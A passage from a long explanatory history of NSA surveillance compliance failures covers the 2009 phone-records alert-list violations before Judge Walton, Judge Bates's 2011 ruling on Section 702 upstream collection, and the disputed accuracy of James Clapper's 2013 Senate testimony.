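Neither the government's first application nor the court's first order mentioned the alert list. The NSA described the list to the court on August 18, 2006, in its first report on the program. It wrote that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the RAS standard. It also wrote that every American number on the list was either already under court-approved surveillance or had been in direct contact with a qualifying foreign number.

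Most of the numbers on the list had no such approval. The total was also wrong, because the NSA had counted the approved numbers on a different list, the "station table", where it recorded its RAS decisions. The NSA repeated much the same description in every later report. In December 2008 it gave the total as 27,090, again from the station table.

The NSA had an early chance to avoid the problem. In April 2006 its inspector general's office suggested spelling out the alert process in the proposed court order, but the Signals Intelligence Directorate, which ran the program, did not adopt the suggestion. On May 25, the day after the court's first order, the directorate asked the agency's lawyers to approve its procedures, which described the daily comparison but did not state outright that the list would include unapproved numbers. A lawyer agreed to the procedures that day and added a reminder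 that analysts could not open the stored records unless a number met the RAS standard.

A different NSA lawyer drafted the report to the court, apparently in the mistaken belief that the alert list worked like one in another NSA program. On Saturday, August 12, he emailed the draft to colleagues, warned them that it was not ready to file, and asked them to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true." The main reviewer in the directorate saw that the draft left out one of the list's two parts, but thought the lawyers' description was legally correct because nobody could search the stored records with an unapproved number.

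The lawyer seems to have relied on the reviewer to check his facts, while the reviewer seems to have deferred to his text as a legal judgment. Alexander wrote that the people involved had never fully understood what the others meant by the terms in the report. Judge Howard received the report on August 17, and the next day he had an NSA witness affirm in court that it was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge.

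Alexander also told the court that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the phone records system. That probably contributed to the error, but anyone who knew that the list included unapproved numbers and had read the report would have seen the contradiction, even without understanding the whole system. Alexander named eleven NSA employees who knew or may have known about the unapproved numbers, most of them since May 2006. Five of the eleven were on the distribution list for the reports to the court, though he pointed out that this did not prove they knew what the reports said.

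The inspector general's office also missed the error. In September 2006 it concluded that the NSA's controls were adequate and in several respects went beyond what the court required. It had concentrated on searches of the stored records, partly because the directorate had indicated in internal correspondence that all the numbers on the alert list had RAS approval, which was false but which the court also believed.

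His office did recommend regularly comparing the log of searches with the list of approved numbers. Managers agreed but said they would need two more programmers to do it. Oversight and operational staff met every month to monitor the program until January 2008, when managers decided the meetings were no longer necessary.

Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem on January 9, 2009, during a briefing at the NSA. They had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, but the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the issue then. This time they asked about the alert process and suspected that the directorate's description did not match what the court had been told. They emailed the NSA that day to check. The agency confirmed most of their understanding on January 14, and the department notified the court on January 15.

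The NSA then tried to repair the alert list but loaded the wrong numbers. It shut the process down on January 24. Four days later, Walton wrote that he was "exceptionally concerned about what appears to be a flagrant violation" of the court's order. He asked the government seven questions, including who had known, and asked whether he should hold anyone in contempt or refer the matter to investigators. His order is in the file that Burton (2009), an acting assistant attorney general, sent to the intelligence and judiciary committees on March 5.

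### The "archived data" explanation

The NSA attributed the unapproved searches to how staff had interpreted the phrase "archived data" in the court's orders. The orders allowed "access to the archived data" only with a number that met the RAS standard. According to Alexander, the NSA normally used "archived data" to mean information already stored in the databases that analysts used, not information the agency was still processing. Staff who read the order that way thought they could compare new records with any number, as long as they applied the RAS standard before opening the database.

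Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The RAS requirement was a critical part of the safeguards, and the government had proposed it. He could not see why the court would have applied it only to records in a particular database. He wrote that the NSA's reading would have made compliance "merely optional", because the agency decided where to put incoming records and when to archive them, and could avoid the requirement by searching records before archiving them.

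Alexander had also suggested that the lawyers' approval of the procedures was unsurprising because the NSA could lawfully collect the calls of the unapproved numbers under its other powers, chiefly Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence collection. Walton answered that if this was the reason, the problem came from the NSA's decision to treat court-ordered records about Americans like the rest of its collection, not from a misunderstanding about terminology. The government later accepted much of this criticism. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed that August, acknowledged that the NSA had in several instances handled the records like its other collections, without enough regard for the special rules.

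The explanation is also incomplete. It may account for why NSA staff thought the alert list was lawful, but not for why the agency told the court that the numbers were approved. If staff believed the RAS standard did not apply to the list, they had no reason to claim that the numbers met it. That claim came from the drafting lawyer's separate mistake about how the list worked. The false description concealed the violation from the judge, the one person outside the executive branch who could have stopped it. An accurate report in August 2006 would have shown him how the NSA was reading his order, and he could have corrected the reading then.

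### More violations and failed fixes

Analysts had also been searching the phone records by hand with numbers that lacked RAS approval, often without realizing which database they were in. Besides the alert list, another automated tool had been searching the records since the program began.

| Reported to the court | Who or what searched | Unapproved numbers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2008 | 31 analysts | 2,373 | Five days in April 2008 |
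| December 11, 2008 | One analyst | 5 | Not stated |
| January 26, 2009 | Two analysts | 280 | About December 10, 2008 to January 23, 2009 |
| February 26, 2009 | Three analysts | 14 | November 5, 2008 to January 22, 2009 |
| February 26, 2009 | Second automated tool | Not stated | May 2006 to February 18, 2009 |

All the numbers the analysts used were foreign. The NSA had trained the 31 analysts on the court's rules. After discovering their searches, it suspended their access until they had more training. It also changed the search tool so that analysts had to confirm they were entering the phone records. The analyst reported in December had not installed the new version of the tool. The two analysts reported in January apparently made their searches after the NSA had fully introduced the change.

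The name of the second automated tool is still secret. An analyst could use it to find out whether the NSA held records on a phone number, how many calls the number had made or received, how many different contacts it had, and the dates of its first and last calls. The tool did not show who the contacts were. Its results combined the court-ordered phone records with intelligence from other sources, without showing which was which. In its later review of the program, NSA (2009) acknowledged that analysts without permission to use the phone records had unknowingly been using them through this tool.

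In its first filing, on February 17, the government had assured Walton that an audit had so far found no improper searches by analysts since November other than those by the two it had already reported. Nine days later it disclosed the other three analysts and the second tool. It told him that a new technical block, installed on February 20, should prevent further searches of this kind and that he did not need to take further action. Lawfare summarized the filing as another case of the government finding problems and saying it had fixed them.

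Walton refused to accept the new software as proof that the NSA had solved the problem, for several reasons:

- The NSA was still reviewing its systems, and he saw little reason to think it had found the last violation. A block designed for one fault might do nothing about another.
- The previous software change had failed to prevent hundreds of further violations.
- In a separate matter before another judge of the court, the NSA had relied on filters to prevent it from collecting too much. It later found that one filter had not worked since a collection site opened in July 2008, and that a newly installed system lacked a patch that might have prevented a violation.

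The judge concluded that the safeguards had been violated so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". He also wrote that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying. This was a harder problem than a false statement in a report, because even an official who wanted to tell the court the truth would not have known it.

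### Getting the authority back

Walton let the NSA continue collecting the records because the government had repeatedly told the court that they were vital to national security, and he thought stopping the collection would be imprudent. But he barred the agency from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each search first. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search immediately and explain the search to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The restrictions would last until the government had restored the court's confidence that it would follow the rules.

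Walton also questioned whether the program was worth keeping. The government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that began with tips from the phone records. Walton replied that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem very significant, though identifying an unknown terrorist in the United States would be. He wrote that after almost three years, it was time for the government to justify holding so much information about Americans.

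The order required the government to file sworn statements on the program's value, a full account of the violations and remedies, and its proposed safeguards. An official also had to swear that the NSA had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked. In the meantime, on March 17, the court approved its first batch of numbers for searching.

The NSA finished an "end-to-end review" of the program on June 25. Its engineers, lawyers and analysts had drawn a diagram of the whole system, divided it into 248 components and checked it against 93 requirements. They found nine new areas of concern. The agency attributed the failures to several causes, chiefly "a basic lack of shared understanding" among the people responsible for the program's operations, technology, law and oversight. For example, its oversight office had not known that one database of call records existed, so it had never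 audited it. Sample audits of that database later found no improper searches.

The review also described a problem with the station table, the list behind the totals given to the court. Between May 2006 and February 2009, the NSA had marked about 3,000 American numbers as RAS-approved without the legal review the court required. In November 2006, it had told the court that it had stopped adding certain American numbers to the alert list without that review. This was true, but the NSA had kept adding such numbers to the station table.

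The August report to the court also disclosed that the NSA had generally followed its ordinary rules for sharing information about Americans instead of the court's stricter ones. Analysts at the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to open unfiltered search results in an NSA database. The court had already ordered the NSA to include in its final report an explanation of its sharing of results outside the agency, according to a list of released documents on PogoWasRight.

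The Justice Department dated that final report August 19. The department attached the review and declarations from the directors of the NSA and FBI, and argued that the NSA had corrected the violations through technical changes, better training and new oversight. As evidence of the program's value, it now cited 27 full FBI investigations, opened by the end of 2008 and based at least partly on tips from the phone records. It planned to ask only for permission to resume manual searches, so the alert list would stay off. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket page also lists a presentation to the court dated September 1.

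The court lifted the case-by-case requirement that month, about six months after imposing it, according to the government's statement reposted as *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013). Walton had made the NSA prove much more than it had before, but the evidence was still the agency's own tests and sworn statements.

### Whether the errors were honest

The government maintained throughout that it had made mistakes but had not tried to deceive anyone. It told Walton that contempt would be the wrong response because criminal contempt requires a willful violation. It also said the NSA had already reported the matter to the appropriate investigators. Alexander accepted that the false descriptions had kept the court from judging for itself whether the NSA was obeying its orders. He said he had found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court or withheld information from people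 overseeing the program.

Much of the evidence fits this account. Someone trying to deceive a judge would be unlikely to email colleagues asking them to make sure that every word was true. The directorate had sent the agency's lawyers a written description of the daily comparison, and it described the process to the Justice Department when asked. The NSA could also have asked the court for permission to compare unapproved numbers, so it had no obvious need to lie.

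But Alexander was reporting on his own agency, and parts of his declaration are harder to explain as simple confusion. Several employees knew or may have known the true facts while receiving the reports, and the directorate had given the inspector general the same false assurance that went to the court. This suggests that people within the NSA took too little care to find out what the court believed, though it does not prove deceit. Walton did not decide whether anyone had lied, and his March order held no one in contempt. He wrote that the harm was the same whatever had caused the errors, because for more than two years neither the court nor the government could stop the daily violations.

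The claim that the government reported its own errors is accurate, with some qualifications. Justice Department lawyers, not the NSA, noticed that the description was false, and they told the court within a week. The NSA itself found the second automated tool and the searches by three more analysts, but the government acknowledged that it made those discoveries through checks prompted by Walton's January order, which had raised the possibility of contempt. The earlier searches by 31 analysts took place in April 2008, and the government did not tell the court about them until October.

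Congress heard about the violations long before the public did. According to its 2013 statement, the government began informing the intelligence and judiciary committees in February 2009. It also sent them the end-to-end review, according to its July 2 letter to Walton. The letter appears on the ACLU's page *DOJ Letter to Judge Walton on 2009 NSA FISA Business Records Report* (2013).

### Similar errors about internet metadata

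The NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata, such as records of who emailed whom, ran under separate orders with similar rules. On January 28, 2009, Walton ordered the government to find out whether the NSA was complying with those orders too. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread Internet Dragnet Dump 3 Early 2009 Documents* (2014), a blogger's reading of the declassified file, the government replied that only one practice had broken the rules, when several had. The NSA had traced contacts beyond the two hops the court allowed, and had run searches on Americans without checking whether the suspicion against them was based on activity protected by the First Amendment. The government has kept some of the other violations secret.

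The government later admitted a more serious error. The court had authorized the NSA to collect only metadata, but emptywheel reports, from the same documents, that the agency had been collecting some content since the program began. After the admission, the NSA decided not to apply for another renewal, and Walton ordered it to stop collecting data and not to use what it already held. The government filed its end-to-end report on the internet program only after that.

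## PRISM, upstream collection and the court's 2011 finding

The errors Judge Walton dealt with in 2009 concerned records about calls and emails. In 2011 the surveillance court learned that it had also misunderstood a program that collected the contents of messages. The court had approved Section 702 collection believing that the NSA took individual messages with some link to a foreign target. Some of the NSA's equipment actually took whole bundles of messages whenever one of them mentioned a target, and the rest of a bundle could include messages between two people inside the United States.

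### How Section 702 collection worked

PCLOB gave the fullest public account of the program in its July 2014 report on Section 702. An NSA analyst chose a foreigner who appeared to be abroad and was likely to have or receive intelligence of a kind covered by the government's yearly filings with the court. The analyst then linked that person to a "selector", which could be an identifier such as an email address or phone number but not a keyword or a person's name. Two senior analysts reviewed the grounds for believing the person was foreign and abroad before the NSA "tasked" the selector, or began using it to collect communications. The government estimated that it had about 89,000 targets in 2013.

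Under PRISM, the FBI sent the selector on the NSA's behalf to the company that ran the account, such as an email provider. The company had already received a directive, a written order to assist, that required it to turn over messages to and from that account. The NSA received all of these messages and passed some to the CIA and the FBI.

Upstream collection relied on the companies that run the internet's main cables and switches. These companies carry everyone's traffic and have no account to look up, so equipment on the line had to pick out messages in transit. The traffic first went through a filter meant to discard messages between people inside the United States, for example by checking internet addresses. The equipment then searched what remained for selectors, such as a target's email address, and sent the NSA anything that contained one. This allowed the NSA to collect messages "about"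 a target, in which two other people had included the target's address. For phone calls, upstream collection covered only calls to or from a target's number.

PRISM supplied far more internet messages than upstream collection did. In the first half of 2011, 127,718,854 of the messages in the NSA's system came from PRISM and 13,256,067, or about 9 percent, came from upstream collection, according to the Justice Department's *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011). Judge John Bates, who reviewed the program that year, put the yearly total at more than 250 million.

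### The dispute over "direct access"

The first public argument about Section 702 was over the PRISM stories of June 2013. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and FBI were tapping directly into the central servers of nine American internet companies, and the *Guardian* reported that the NSA had direct access to their systems. A leaked slide described PRISM as collection "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and others.

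The companies denied it. Google said that the government had no direct access or "back door" to its servers, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. Two days later Clapper's office said that the government did not take information from company servers unilaterally. The *Post* revised its story to mention another classified document, which described NSA staff sending instructions to equipment at company-controlled locations.

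PCLOB's account supports the companies and Clapper's office over the first news stories on the main point, since the government sent selectors and the companies handed over the matching messages. The reporters' claim came from a slide that someone at the NSA had written for colleagues, without the care that a description for outsiders would need. Apple's denial could also be true but uninformative, because PRISM was the government's internal name and a company could receive orders without ever hearing it. The NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, told PCLOB in March 2014 that the companies had known about the collection.

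### What the upstream equipment collected

Data crosses the internet in small packets. The NSA's upstream equipment collected "transactions", groups of packets that a computer can assemble into something usable. A transaction might be a single email, or it might contain many messages. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) compares the second kind to a snapshot of someone's inbox. If a selector appeared anywhere in a transaction with many messages, the NSA collected all of them. The equipment generally could not tell at the moment of collection whether a transaction held one message or many, and it could not extract only the message containing the selector.

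Suppose a woman in Chicago opened an inbox showing twenty messages, one of which contained a target's email address. The filter was supposed to discard her traffic, but it could let the data through if it passed through a foreign server or an international cable that the NSA monitored. The NSA would then receive all twenty messages, including one from her sister in Denver. A single email between the sisters could get through the same way if it mentioned the target's address.

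The court had known that upstream collection picked up messages "about" targets, and had approved certain categories of them. It had not known about the bundles, and it had understood that the filters would stop purely domestic messages except in "theoretically possible" cases.

### From the May letter to the October opinion

The government filed its yearly requests to renew Section 702 collection on April 20 and 22, 2011. On April 21, the NSA explained to lawyers at the Justice Department and in the DNI's office how its upstream equipment worked. The Justice Department wrote to Bates on May 2. The letter is in the files that the Department of Justice (2017) released to Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter.

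The department titled its letter a "clarification" and called the bundles "single Internet communications". In an order on May 9, Bates wrote that the letter could be read to mean that the court had already authorized collecting the bundles. He called the matter one of "serious concern" and asked how long the NSA had been collecting them and how this fit with what the government had told the court. He also asked about a criminal law against knowingly using or disclosing the results of unauthorized electronic surveillance.

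On June 1 the government answered that the NSA had been collecting the bundles since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008. More questions followed, and on July 8 Bates told senior Justice Department officials that he was still unsure whether he could approve the program. On July 14 the government made its second request for more time. Existing collection continued during the review, as the law allowed.

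Until then the government had said that the NSA had never found a purely domestic message in its upstream collection. The NSA now examined a random sample by hand, and on August 16 the government reported that the sample contained some. The earlier assurance had been weak evidence that there were none, because analysts had no reason to look for such messages. At a hearing on September 7, John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, said that analysts would ordinarily consider them of no interest and not pursue them.

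Bates spent much of the hearing on gaps in the sample. The NSA had deleted some messages before drawing it, and he wanted to know whether this had distorted the results. The government reported two days later that the deletions came to 18,446 transactions, about 0.14 percent of the total, too few to matter much. Bates also pointed out that the NSA had looked for domestic messages only in the bundles. When an official conceded that some of the single messages might be domestic too, Bates suggested that this was "more than possible."

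The government made its last filing on September 13, and Bates ruled on October 3 in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 81-page *Memorandum Opinion*.

### Working through the estimate

The NSA's sample contained 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million upstream transactions from the first half of 2011, so each one stood for about 263 others. The agency sorted them as follows:

- 45,359 single messages
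- 4,847 bundles with no sign of a purely domestic message
- 10 bundles with at least one purely domestic message
- 224 bundles that analysts could not classify

Multiplying the ten bundles by 263 gives about 2,600 in six months, or 5,300 a year. Ten is a small number to extrapolate from, so the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965 for the six months. Bates doubled that range to get roughly 2,000 to 10,000 bundles a year. He thought the true figure might be slightly higher because some of the 224 uncategorized bundles might also have contained a domestic message.

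The estimate for single messages was much less certain. The NSA gave Bates no figure, only an assurance that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among bundles, so he used the rate for bundles. Ten of 5,081 bundles, or 0.197 percent, contained domestic messages. Applied to about 11.9 million single messages collected in six months, that rate gives roughly 23,000 domestic messages, or 46,000 a year. Bates presented 46,000 as an upper limit, but he also wrote that the NSA "likely" collected tens of thousands of domestic messages in this way.

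The evidence for "likely" was thin. In the 48 hours after the hearing, analysts checked all 45,359 single messages and found none that was purely domestic. They used technical data to rule this out for 41,272 messages and read the other 4,087. Only 25 of those did not seem to be to or from a target's account, and each of the 25 had at least one party abroad. If a random sample of that size contains no purely domestic messages, the true number is probably below about 1,600 a year (with 95 percent confidence), provided the analysts would have recognized one. Bates mentioned the check in a footnote but not its result. The often-repeated figure of tens of thousands of purely domestic messages therefore depends heavily on an upper limit that the NSA's own check suggests was much too high.

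That figure did not decide the case, because Bates reasoned that a domestic message mentioning a target was at least likely to contain foreign intelligence. He was more worried about messages that had no connection to a target and that the NSA had collected only because they were bundled with one that did. To estimate how many of these involved Americans, he divided the bundles by who was using the account.

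| Account user | Bundles a year | Bates's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A target abroad | 300,000–400,000 | Least troubling, because the messages were presumably to or from the target |
| Someone else, in the United States | 7,740–8,340 | Most of the person's messages were probably with others in the country |
| Someone else, abroad | At least 1.3 million | If only 1 percent held one message involving an American, that would be over 10,000 messages |
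| Unknown | 97,000–140,000 | Probably added substantially to the total |

He concluded from these figures that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of messages a year from Americans, or people in the United States, who had little or no relationship to a target. The 1 percent was only an illustration, but with so many bundles, even a very low rate would produce a large number of such messages.

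### What Bates decided

Bates rejected the government's argument that it collected domestic messages unintentionally because it had filters to keep them out. The filters were working as designed, and the NSA now knew that domestic messages would get through. But the statute prohibited intentionally collecting a message only if the NSA knew, when it collected the message, that everyone involved was in the United States, and its equipment could not determine that. Bates therefore found that the method of collection met the statute's terms, although he wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law.

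The program failed the court's review because of how the government proposed to handle messages after collecting them. An analyst who wanted to use one message in a bundle would have to check it first, but would not have to do anything about the others unless one was recognizably domestic. The bundle would then stay in the database for at least five years with no mark to warn the next analyst. The statute required procedures that minimized the retention of Americans' information, and Bates thought the proposed ones tended to maximize it. The government had not shown why it could not mark the bundles, restrict access to them or delete them sooner.

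Bates also found a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. He accepted that foreign intelligence collection of this kind needed no warrant, so he had to decide whether the intrusion was reasonable given what the government gained. The bundles at issue came from at most about 5.4 percent of the program's internet collection. The government stressed that the protected messages were a small share of the total, but Bates replied that tens of thousands a year was still "a very large number" and that these messages did not serve the program's purpose.

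Bates approved PRISM, the phone collection, and the upstream collection of both single messages and bundles from targets' own accounts. He gave the government 30 days to correct the problems with the remaining bundles or stop collecting them.

In a footnote he wrote that he was "troubled" that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program." One of the earlier two was the false account of phone record searches that Walton dealt with in 2009. The description of the other remains secret, but it was probably the internet metadata program.

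### Whether the government misled the court

Georgetown Law's catalogue of surveillance documents summarizes the October opinion as holding that the NSA "misled the Court". Bates's language supports this, at least as a description of the effect. He wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe". A year later, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), he wrote that the government had "materially misrepresented" upstream collection. He dated the inaccurate descriptions to 2006, before Section 702 existed, which means judges had spent about five years approving a program that differed from the real one.

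Wittes and Bateman emphasize that Bates knew about the problem only because the government had told him. They see the months of questions that followed as evidence of robust oversight. The Justice Department wrote to the court eleven days after hearing from the NSA, while it was still working out what the information meant. The NSA then did a laborious count, and Bates used the results against it. He did not find that anyone had lied, and at the hearing he told the officials they had been "very responsible" and "very helpful". PCLOB reported in 2014 that it had seen no sign of any attempt to get around the legal limits.

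This is a good defense of what the government did after April 21, 2011, but it does not account for the previous five years. People at the NSA must have known that the equipment collected transactions, because they had to process those transactions. It is less clear whether any of them knew that the court believed otherwise. The Justice Department did not explain in its May letter why the NSA had not raised the matter sooner.

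The phrase "single Internet communications" suggests one innocent explanation. An engineer may count whatever the equipment captures in one piece as one communication, while a judge who reads the same word pictures an email. The filings could then have seemed accurate to the people who knew the system best. But the phrase would also have helped a lawyer who wanted the old filings to remain technically true, and it is unclear from the evidence which explanation is right.

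PCLOB found that the rules and descriptions the court relied on were scattered across affidavits, letters, hearing transcripts and earlier opinions, which would have made either kind of error harder to catch. The board recommended that the government gather them into its yearly filings and give the court random samples of its targeting decisions, so that judges could see some of how the program actually worked.

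### The November fix and the purge

According to Wittes and Chong (2013) in *The NSA Documents, Part III*, the government considered appealing but revised its procedures instead. It submitted the revisions on October 31, and Bates approved them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of November 30, 2011.

The NSA now had to put the riskiest bundles, those from accounts whose user was in the United States or could not be located, in a separate database. Only specially trained analysts could open them, and they had to destroy any bundle that contained a purely domestic message. A bundle that passed this check could go into the general database, but with a permanent mark. Before using a message from any bundle, an analyst had to check and record whether the message was domestic and whether it was to, from or about a target. If it had no connection to a target and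 involved an American, the analyst could use it only to protect someone from an immediate threat to life. The NSA also had to delete upstream internet data after two years instead of five.

Bates had suggested several of these measures in October, before the government had shown whether they were feasible. At the September hearing, an official had said that marking the bundles would clearly be better but that nobody had assessed whether the NSA could do it, yet less than two months later the agency was marking them. The government had also promised that analysts would not search upstream data using Americans' names or addresses, but the NSA reported in 2016 that analysts had often broken this rule.

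The new procedures left open what to do with the data already in the NSA's databases. The government argued in November 2011 that the criminal law Bates had asked about did not apply to that data. In April 2012, it told the court that the NSA had made a "corporate decision" to purge all the upstream data from before October 31, 2011 that it could identify. The NSA had finished by that September, except for data in some systems where it could no longer tell what had come from upstream collection. It also told the recipients of certain intelligence reports based on the old data not to use them without its approval. Bates decided that these steps had resolved the outstanding issues and did not rule on the government's argument about the criminal law.

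### The estimate that senators requested

While the NSA was counting messages for Bates, Senators Wyden and Udall were asking how many Americans Section 702 affected. They requested an estimate in April 2011 and wrote to Clapper on July 14. The White House budget office had said in 2007 that it would probably be impossible to count the people in the United States whose communications the government had reviewed. The senators asked whether this was still true, and whether officials could at least estimate the number. Clapper replied on July 26 but declined to provide numbers or describe compliance incidents, according to emptywheel's *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017).

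July 14 was also the day the NSA drew its sample for the court. Emptywheel calls Clapper's refusal "brazen" and argues that the 48-hour check in September proved the NSA could quickly produce rough figures when it had to. The comparison is somewhat unfair. The senators wanted to know about people affected by the whole program, including PRISM, which supplied 91 percent of the internet messages. The NSA was counting purely domestic messages in the other 9 percent, and in September its analysts already had the sample. Finding out whether someone is American can also require the NSA to research a person it would otherwise ignore.

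But the senators had also asked whether an estimate was possible, and officials could have told them in a classified reply that the NSA was examining a random sample of upstream messages for the surveillance court. That would have been useful to Wyden and Udall, who sat on the committee responsible for overseeing the program. Bates could refuse to renew the collection if he did not get figures, but the two senators had no comparable power.

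The senators then asked the inspectors general for an estimate. In June 2012 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Charles McCullough, passed on the NSA's view that producing one was beyond its inspector general's capacity and would itself violate Americans' privacy. In December the Senate voted 52 to 43 against an amendment by Wyden that would have required a report on the subject.

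In 2014, PCLOB concluded that the core of Section 702 was lawful and valuable, but that some features brought the program close to the limit of what the Fourth Amendment allows. One of them was the unknown and possibly large number of Americans' communications that the program collected. The board recommended several narrower counts, which the NSA might manage more easily, rather than a single total. These included the number of phone calls with one party in the United States and the number of upstream internet messages that began or ended there.

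Dan Coats, who became DNI in 2017, told Wyden at his confirmation hearing that he would do everything he could to get him a number. That June he said producing one was still infeasible. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024 without an estimate.

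## James Clapper's 2013 Senate testimony

Clapper's false statement to the Senate grew out of a remark at a hackers' conference the year before. On July 27, 2012, NSA director Keith Alexander spoke at DEF CON in Nevada, where someone in the audience asked whether the agency really kept a file on everyone. "Absolutely not," he replied, adding that the story about "millions or hundreds of millions of dossiers on people" was absolutely false. Alexander gave this account in the NSA's letter to Senator Ron Wyden that November.

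His answer may have been literally true, because a dossier is usually a file compiled on one person, not a database of calling records. But most listeners would have concluded that the NSA held nothing on ordinary Americans, when it had records of most of their phone calls. According to *Secret Law* (2012), Wyden's timeline of his efforts, he and Mark Udall asked Alexander on October 10 whether the agency collected "any" type of data at all on that many Americans.

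Alexander declined to answer in public. He wrote that a complete reply would include classified information, and that the DNI had recently addressed "these very questions" in a classified letter of August 24. That letter probably did not address the question about "any" data, which Wyden and Udall first asked in October. It replied to four questions about Section 702 that thirteen senators had asked in July. Wyden's office listed Alexander's reply among the correspondence on its website in December 2012, so the public could see that the NSA had declined to answer.

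### The hearing

Senator Ron Wyden next sent the question to Clapper's office, a day before the Senate Intelligence Committee's open hearing on March 12, 2013. He explained in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013) that he did this so that Clapper "would be prepared to answer".

The official transcript is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2013). Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, began by asking members to avoid questions with classified answers, since a closed session would follow immediately. Clapper then complained that officials could not check their spoken answers for secrets in advance. If they asked to move a subject to the closed session, he said, "it's not to evade, but rather to protect our intelligence sources and methods". When a senator later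 asked about Iran's oil exports, Philip Goldberg, a State Department witness, deferred the exact quantity to the closed session.

Wyden asked his question near the end of a hearing that lasted almost two hours. He quoted Alexander's remark and said that after a dozen years on the committee he did not really know what a "dossier" was in this context. He asked for a yes or no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions, or hundreds of millions, of Americans". Clapper said, "No, sir." When Wyden asked, "It does not?", Clapper replied, "Not wittingly. There are cases where they could inadvertently, perhaps, collect, but not wittingly." Wyden thanked him and promised more questions in writing, and the next senator asked about al-Qaeda.

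The answer was false because of the phone records program. Wyden's staff soon called Clapper's office on a secure line. Wyden's spokesman said the office acknowledged the inaccuracy but refused to correct the public record, according to *Fire James Clapper*, a memorandum by former officials in Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity. Clapper's general counsel, Robert Litt, later gave much the same account. Both sides agree that Clapper's office knew within days that he had misinformed the public, and the office did not correct the answer publicly before Snowden's documents appeared.

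### Clapper's explanations

At first, Clapper defended his answer. On June 6, the day after the first Snowden story, he told the *National Journal* that he had said the NSA "does not voyeuristically pore through U.S. citizens' e-mails", and that he stood by it. But neither he nor Wyden had mentioned email in the exchange.

Two days later he gave NBC's Andrea Mitchell an interview, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published. He compared Wyden's question to "when are you going to stop beating your wife", which nobody can safely answer with yes or no. He said he had therefore replied in the "most truthful or least most untruthful manner, by saying, 'No.'" He also said that he and Wyden might understand "collection" differently. He described the world's communications as a huge library, and said that to him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book off the shelf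 and reading it. He conceded that some people would find this "too cute by half".

On June 21, Clapper (2013) apologized in a letter to Feinstein. He called his answer "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he "simply didn't think of Section 215". He said he had been thinking about the content of communications, particularly under Section 702, because officials had just spent a year persuading Congress to renew that law. By his account, he later realized that Wyden had meant the phone records. The letter became public on July 2.

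After the *New York Times* repeated the charge that Clapper had lied, Litt responded in *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* (2014). He wrote that Wyden's staff had provided the question the day before but Clapper had not seen it, and that Clapper was "surprised and distressed" when his own staff pointed out the mistake. A blogger who had been counting such defenses titled her post on the letter *Obviously Bogus Clapper Exoneration Attempt 4.0* (emptywheel). In May 2015 Litt went further and told a panel that Clapper "had absolutely forgotten the existence of the 215 program", as quoted in Techdirt's *Latest Explanation For James Clapper Lying About 'Essential' NSA Spy Program* (2015). Clapper was still giving a version of this account in March 2019, when he said on CNN, "I didn't lie, I made a big mistake" (The Washington Times).

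### Whether the explanations fit together

The accounts from June 21 onward broadly agree that Clapper's staff had not shown him the question, that he was thinking of Section 702, and that he misunderstood what Wyden was asking. Some evidence supports this. Alexander had been talking about Section 702 in the remark that Wyden quoted, and Congress had renewed that law less than three months before the hearing. Clapper's word "inadvertently" also makes some sense if he meant Section 702, but none if he meant the phone records, which the NSA collected on purpose.

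The NBC interview is much harder to reconcile with the letter. Someone who chooses the least untruthful answer knows that it is partly untrue, so he must be knowingly leaving something out. If Clapper had not thought of the phone records, it is unclear what he was leaving out. He also told Mitchell that he had been thinking of "looking at the Dewey Decimal numbers" of the books in his imaginary library, and the numbers seem to stand for metadata. If so, he had metadata in mind at the hearing, yet he wrote two weeks after the interview that he had not thought of the metadata program.

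Clapper's sentence about the Dewey Decimal numbers is muddled, and on a more charitable reading he may have meant only that looking at such numbers did not count as collection. He also used the words "in retrospect", so he may have been describing how the question looked to him in June. But he did not keep to his special meaning of "collection" throughout the interview. When Mitchell asked whether the government kept the data forever, Clapper said that officials ensured "the data collected is not held in perpetuity", using the word in its ordinary sense.

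Litt's statement that Clapper had forgotten the program existed is harder to believe than Clapper's own claim that he did not think of it. A busy official can easily connect a question to the wrong program, but forgetting one that covered most of the country's phone calls is a much larger lapse. Clapper also had reason to remember the program, because Senator Ron Wyden's timeline shows that Wyden raised the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act with him at an open hearing in February 2011.

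Litt also argued that Clapper's answer was accurate if it referred to the content of communications, but even this is questionable. Alexander's 2012 letter described Americans' messages collected under Section 702 as "lawfully but incidentally intercepted", which does not mean that the agency collected them unknowingly. In July 2011, Clapper's office declined to tell Wyden how many people were affected, saying that finding out was "not reasonably possible". If so, Clapper had no good basis for ruling out that the number was in the millions.

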